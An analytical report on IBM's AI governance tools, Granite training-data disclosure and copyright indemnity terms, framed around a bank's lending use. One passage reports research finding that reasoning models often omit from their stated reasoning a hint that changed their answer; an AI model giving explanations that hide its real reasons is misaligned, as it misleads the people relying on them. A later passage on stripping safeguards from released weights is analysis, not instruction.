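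When the language model answers a mortgage question, the bank might want to know which documents the answer came from. The faithfulness check can identify the source sentences that contributed most to the answer, but only if the bank runs the check with IBM's fine-tuned models, according to IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric* (2025). A customer could then read the fee schedule herself, which is useful but closer to having a citation than an explanation.

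A third kind of explanation would show why a large model reasoned as it did. Krishna told Axios at the launch that large models can't be explained this way, the same week IBM promised "explainable outcomes". IBM's documentation still says business users can easily explain and understand models that have gone through its evaluations. That claim is defensible for a small loan model with a dozen inputs, but Krishna's account is more accurate for large language models.

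Asking the language model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures may not apply today. But a bank still can't assume that a model's explanation for refusing an applicant is the real one. If the bank must give applicants a reason, it would be safer to leave the decision to the conventional model and use the language model to draft the letter.

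### When the system acts

The bank's next step is an agent that requests missing documents, orders a credit report, updates the applicant's file and sends the offer. A loan officer can correct a mistaken recommendation, but can't take back an email the agent has sent to the wrong customer. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 82 percent of the time. A task with fifty steps, the number Thomas was sceptical about in 2025, succeeds only about 36 percent of the time.

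IBM extended its governance software to agents in mid-2025. Converge Digest's *IBM Debuts New Platform to Manage Agentic AI Risk at Scale* reported that IBM had linked watsonx.governance to its security software, Guardium, to find "shadow agents" that staff had set up without telling anyone. This partly fixes a basic weakness of the registration process, which can't assess a system nobody has registered. On 26 June IBM added a record type and an approval workflow for agents, and included their risks in its atlas. In July it added a catalogue of agents and tools and a way to compare test results for different versions of an agent, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025).

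These tests cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. IBM's *Agent Ops* sets targets for an agent to make at least 90% of the expected tool calls and for at least 50% of the calls it makes to be correct. An agent that makes twenty calls could therefore meet the second target even if ten are wrong. That may be fine if the wrong calls are unnecessary searches of the bank's records, but not if they are payments. The bank would need a much stricter target for any action it can't undo.

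Watsonx Orchestrate can also monitor agents while they work. IBM's *Now GA* describes a dashboard for success rates, delays and costs, with a record of each step so that staff can find where a task went wrong. This would help the bank reconstruct how a customer got the wrong offer, though usually after the offer had gone out.

In May 2026 IBM moved further towards blocking bad actions in advance. NAND Research's *Think 2026* (2026) reports that a new version of Orchestrate, then available only to selected customers, would apply the same policies to all of a company's agents, including those built with other suppliers' tools. It would also log the agents' decisions and use of data. IBM also released Sovereign Core for organisations that must control where their data and operations are. It enforces rules in the underlying computer systems while AI is running. NAND Research is an analyst firm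 that works for technology companies, and its report describes these features without testing them.

Rules of this kind suit limits the bank can state exactly. For example, it could require an agent to stop and wait for a person's approval before sending any offer above £50,000. But the bank can't use such a rule to judge whether a £20,000 loan to a particular applicant is a good idea, so it would still need the slower checks on accuracy and bias.

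### Is there evidence that it works?

In June 2026 the research firm Gartner named IBM a Leader in its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that places suppliers according to Gartner's view of their vision and their ability to carry it out. IBM's announcement, *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026), includes Gartner's standard notice that its publications are opinions and not statements of fact. The ranking could help the bank draw up a shortlist of suppliers, but it doesn't measure whether the suppliers' customers make fairer loan decisions or have fewer accidents with AI.

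Ashoori and Byrd also wrote that IBM plans to offer agents that help automate risk and compliance work when a company registers a new use of AI. This could save the bank's staff a lot of form-filling, but it could also make it easier to approve a project without anyone having thought hard about the questions.

Customer reviews are mostly about convenience. *IBM watsonx.governance*, a page on the software review site G2, reports that many users like doing less manual work and find compliance easier, but a common complaint is that the product is complex to set up and hard to learn. The page's summary has no figures for bias found, errors prevented or customers protected.

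No public study appears to show that watsonx.governance reduces harm. IBM's June 2026 survey found fewer incidents at organisations with built-in controls, but it didn't isolate the effect of this product. The bank could collect some evidence by recording how many alerts it receives, how many turn out to be real problems, how long the loan model keeps running after each one, and how many applicants get a different decision as a result.

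## What do disclosed training data and legal indemnity protect a business from?

Disclosed training data help a business judge a model before using it, and an indemnity makes the supplier pay for some copyright and patent claims afterwards. Neither protects the business from a wrong or discriminatory answer. The bank has reason to want both, because watsonx.governance can't show what went into a language model, and a publisher may claim that the model copied its work.

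### What IBM discloses about Granite

IBM (2023) put the first Granite models on general sale on 28 September 2023 and described their training data, which came from the internet, academic work, code, law and finance. IBM said it had filtered out objectionable content, and it published more details of the datasets at the same time.

IBM's technical paper on those models lists 14 sources, including American patents, company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, code from GitHub, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. IBM staff reviewed each dataset before clearing it for use. Software then removed duplicates, blocked certain websites, and filtered out hateful, abusive and low-quality text. This cut the raw data from 6.48 terabytes to 2.07.

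If the record shows that Granite's financial training data came largely from American company filings, the bank can test the model carefully on British mortgage rules. If someone later finds that one of the sources was full of errors, the bank can check whether its model was trained on that source.

However, IBM could document all of its training data and still have problems with it. Common Crawl contains pages whose owners never agreed to AI training. Naming the archive as a source doesn't get their permission, and it may help them decide whom to sue. A filter for abusive language won't remove politely written articles that assume business owners are men. If a web page gives the wrong rule on early repayment, even a perfect record of its source won't correct the error.

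The best outside evidence of IBM's openness is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. The average was 40.69. Of the 23 companies the researchers contacted, seven prepared their own reports. The researchers prepared six more, and companies could respond to their initial scores before the scores were final.

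Developers earn points on the index for publishing information about matters such as data sources, computing power and risk testing. A developer could in principle earn a point by disclosing that it trained on unlicensed books. IBM's score is therefore good evidence that the bank can find out more about Granite than about most rival models, but little evidence that the bank will find that information acceptable.

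IBM also has a certificate for Granite under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility, and that it follows them. A certified developer can still produce a model that gives bad answers.

### The promise to pay

In the same September release, IBM expanded the intellectual property protection it already gave buyers of its hardware and software to cover its own watsonx models. The release quoted Dinesh Nirmal, then senior vice president for products in IBM Software, rather than Thomas. Nirmal presented IBM's "commitment to stand behind" the models as a sign of how carefully it managed them. The protection is the most concrete form of IBM's argument about trust, because IBM would lose money if its confidence in the models were misplaced.

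Indemnity didn't set IBM apart for long. Microsoft had made a similar promise earlier that month, Google soon followed, and OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business announced theirs around Thanksgiving, according to Runtime's *AI vendors promised indemnification against lawsuits. The details are messy*.

Suppose a publisher sues the bank over a paragraph in a mortgage guide that Granite helped to write. Under IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), a version of its base contract for the British public sector, the customer must promptly tell IBM about the claim, supply the information it asks for, and let it control the defence. IBM then pays the amount a court finally awards or the amount of a settlement it has approved.

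These payments are exempt from the contract's general limit on what IBM owes a customer. That limit is 125 percent of the amount paid for the product, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges. If the bank pays IBM £200,000 a year and the publisher wins £3 million, IBM pays the full £3 million. If the bank instead loses £3 million because IBM's service was defective, it can recover at most £250,000.

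The indemnity applies only to patents and copyright, so it would not protect the bank if the model's text revealed a competitor's trade secret or defamed someone. TermScout, a company that reviews contracts, rates another IBM agreement as 70 percent favourable to the customer overall, but 100 percent favourable to IBM in how it divides liability and risk.

### Which models IBM covers

The bank's protection depends on whose model it uses and where it got the model. The table combines IBM's *Choosing a foundation model in watsonx.ai*, last updated in March 2025, with a rule in IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* about copies of Granite obtained elsewhere.

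| Model the bank uses | IBM's indemnity |
|---|---|
| Granite, through watsonx.ai | Yes, without a cap |
| Granite, downloaded from Hugging Face | None |
| Mistral Large, through watsonx.ai | Yes, up to a cap |
| Other outside models, such as Meta's Llama | None; the model's own licence applies |
| A model the bank uploads itself | None; the bank is responsible |

Mistral Large was the only outside model on the covered list in March 2025. IBM has since added newer versions of it to the catalogue, so the bank should confirm that the version it picks is on the current list.

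For covered models, the indemnity applies to both the model and its output. IBM (2025) gives detailed conditions in its October 2025 licence for watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem. Customers install this version on their own machines, and it includes watsonx.ai as a supporting program. A bank that uses watsonx.ai online would need to compare these conditions with those in its own service description.

Under that licence, the bank must have a paid subscription when the model produces the text and be using a supported version. It must switch on all the filters and logging that IBM recommends, and give IBM the logs if there is a claim. It must take reasonable steps that IBM requests to limit the damage, which may mean withdrawing the text. It must also have used the model for a purpose IBM covers and had no reasonable basis to know that the text was likely to infringe.

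With Granite, the mortgage guide would probably qualify, because drafting text is a normal use of the model. But IBM could refuse to pay if a developer had turned off a filter to make the replies faster, or if a compliance officer had noticed that a paragraph matched a published guide and let it through. If the bank had to pulp 40,000 printed copies, the publisher's award wouldn't include the cost of reprinting them.

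The purpose matters more with Mistral Large, because IBM covers an outside model only when a customer uses it to analyse, summarise or classify material, or to extract information from it. Summarising an applicant's bank statements qualifies, but the bank could lose its protection if it also used the model to write the guide.

IBM doesn't protect the bank against claims over a model the bank uploaded. It treats an imported model as the customer's content and makes the customer responsible for complying with the model's licence. The bank would have to seek protection from whoever supplied the model.

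Protection is less certain when a business changes a covered model or its output. IBM treats the customer's prompts and tuning data as customer content, and its base contract excludes claims caused by that content. If the bank tuned Granite on newspaper articles it had no right to copy, and Granite reproduced one, the bank would probably have to pay. The contract also excludes claims based on items IBM didn't provide, such as a photograph that staff added to the guide. Neither document expressly excludes text that staff have edited, but IBM and the bank could easily dispute who wrote the offending sentence.

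### How the rivals compare, and what the critics say

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, promise business customers protection against intellectual property claims in general, which is broader than IBM's cover for patents and copyright, although they exclude trademark claims over output used in trade. They are stricter about editing, and exclude output that someone has "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products OpenAI didn't supply. Read literally, this could exclude any letter that a bank employee corrects or pastes into the bank's own template.

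Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers whose service has adjustable safety settings to apply every protective measure in the documentation, but exempts users of Copilot assistants with fixed settings. Google's terms in early 2024, as quoted by Runtime, excluded output that a customer "knew or should have known was likely infringing".

Kate Downing, a lawyer, thought this sort of condition was unworkable. "You want a lawyer to review every single piece of generated output?" she asked Runtime. A bank clerk can't be expected to recognise a paragraph from a textbook he has never read. Downing also criticised GitHub's terms. The terms for its coding assistant appeared to cover the assistant's suggestions, but GitHub's general terms excluded anything a customer had combined with something else, even though programmers ask for suggestions so they can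 combine them with their own code.

A milder version of Downing's criticism could be made of IBM's condition about knowledge. A customer loses protection if it had a "reasonable basis to know" of the infringement, and a court might decide that a bank with a large legal department should have known more than a corner shop.

However, a supplier that has to pay for infringement has a reason to clean its data. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told Runtime that suppliers were "kind of grading their own homework", but thought they probably wouldn't offer an indemnity without first checking what their systems had used. IBM's terms fit this. It offers unlimited cover for Granite, whose training data it chose, limited cover for Mistral Large, and none for some other models.

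But the incentive depends on the supplier's risk of having to pay. A supplier that expects one claim for every 10,000 customers may find it cheaper to pay the claim than to remove doubtful material from its data. The indemnity is evidence that IBM expects claims over Granite to be rare or cheap, which isn't quite the same as evidence that the data are clean.

### Whom the copyright owners have sued

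American courts reached mixed conclusions about AI training in 2025. Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In February, in Thomson Reuters' case against Ross Intelligence, a judge ruled that Ross had no fair use defence for copying legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed.

In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its models on books, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but added that authors with better evidence of harm to the market for their books might well win.

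The Anthropic case gives the bank a practical reason to care about provenance, because how Anthropic had obtained the books was the expensive part. If a supplier honestly records its sources, that record could help the bank spot similar problems early.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had reproduced. It held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the prompts. The decision was open to appeal, but if other courts took the same view, business customers would need an indemnity less.

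In all these cases, the copyright owners sued the company that built the AI, not a business that used it. Runtime expected this in early 2024, reasoning that plaintiffs would go after "big fish" first. IBM's indemnity is therefore less valuable to the bank for now, because it covers a fairly unlikely event. The lawsuits also give developers a reason to clean their data whether or not they indemnify anyone.

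### What happens when the answer is wrong

The bank is far more likely to find that Granite misstates a fee, or that a model treats applicants from one district unfairly. The indemnity doesn't cover these problems because they don't involve copyright. The Orchestrate licence makes the customer "solely responsible" for the output, apart from the intellectual property promise. IBM also tells users of its platform that models' output is meant "to augment, not replace, human decision-making", and warns that outside models may produce discriminatory content.

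The bank should read two further clauses in the Orchestrate licence before it gives an agent any part in lending. IBM forbids customers to use foundation models for fully automated decisions that could affect a person's legal rights. It also says the product is not intended for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, which include judging creditworthiness, and gives a contact address for customers who want to use it that way.

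These precautions are sensible, and a loan officer can still use an agent to collect documents. But Thomas tells companies to move beyond light-bulb uses and redesign important work around AI, and IBM's lawyers have been more careful about that work than its salesmen. The precautions leave the bank with the risk it probably worries about most, because if an applicant proves discrimination, the bank can't use the indemnity to pass the cost to IBM, however openly IBM disclosed its training data.

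### Thomas's case for open models

Thomas made a broader argument about disclosure in *Open Source, After Mythos*, published on 9 April 2026. He was responding to Anthropic's decision to give only selected defenders of software initial access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Thomas called restricting access "an understandable instinct", but thought it was the wrong principle for the long run.

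Thomas argued that a company can do well by keeping a technology closed while it is a single product, but that once other institutions depend on it, no one company can foresee every fault or misuse, so more people need to be able to examine it. He takes open-source software as his model, because anyone can read, test and repair the code. He argued that AI was now reaching that stage, and that openness had become "a design requirement".

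He also argued that openness changes where profits are made but doesn't eliminate them. When everyone shares the same foundations, companies compete on reliability, trust and knowledge of an industry. Thomas may be right, but IBM owns Red Hat, which sells services around open-source software, so he was describing a market in which his employer already does well.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, though. A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can read a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that way. Outsiders who have the weights can run far more tests on a model, but they may learn as much about its likely faults from a good account of its training data. Thomas's essay doesn't distinguish releasing weights from disclosing training data, and a company could do either without the other.

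Releasing the weights of a model like Mythos also creates a danger, because attackers can download them, remove the safeguards, and run the model unmonitored. The developer can't take the copies back. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers can fix it and users can install the new version. But the flaws Mythos finds are in other people's software. Thousands of researchers could study the model without repairing the bank's old payment system, while a criminal used it to break in.

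Thomas reasonably worries that a few companies will keep all the knowledge to themselves, but publishing the weights isn't the only answer. A developer could let independent researchers and government testers examine a dangerous model under supervision, and give defenders time to make repairs before releasing it more widely. Thomas didn't explicitly ask Anthropic to publish Mythos's weights, and some of what he wrote would fit this compromise. His case is easier to accept for a model like Granite, because a criminal gains little from a program that summarises mortgage documents, and outside testers may well find faults that IBM missed.

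IBM doesn't apply the design requirement to everything it sells. The watsonx.ai catalogue contains many models with published weights, including Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but also Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral kept private. IBM also offers a gateway to other providers' models. Thomas could defend this as customer choice, which he has promoted since the launch, and a bank may have good reasons to want a closed model for a particular job. But this leaves customers to enforce any openness requirement for critical systems themselves.

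The indemnity shows how IBM makes money from an open model. The bank can download Granite from Hugging Face, inspect it and run it for free, but IBM won't defend it against a copyright claim. If the bank uses the same model through watsonx.ai, it pays for each request and gets unlimited cover. IBM is giving away the model and selling the assurance, which is close to the market Thomas described in April.
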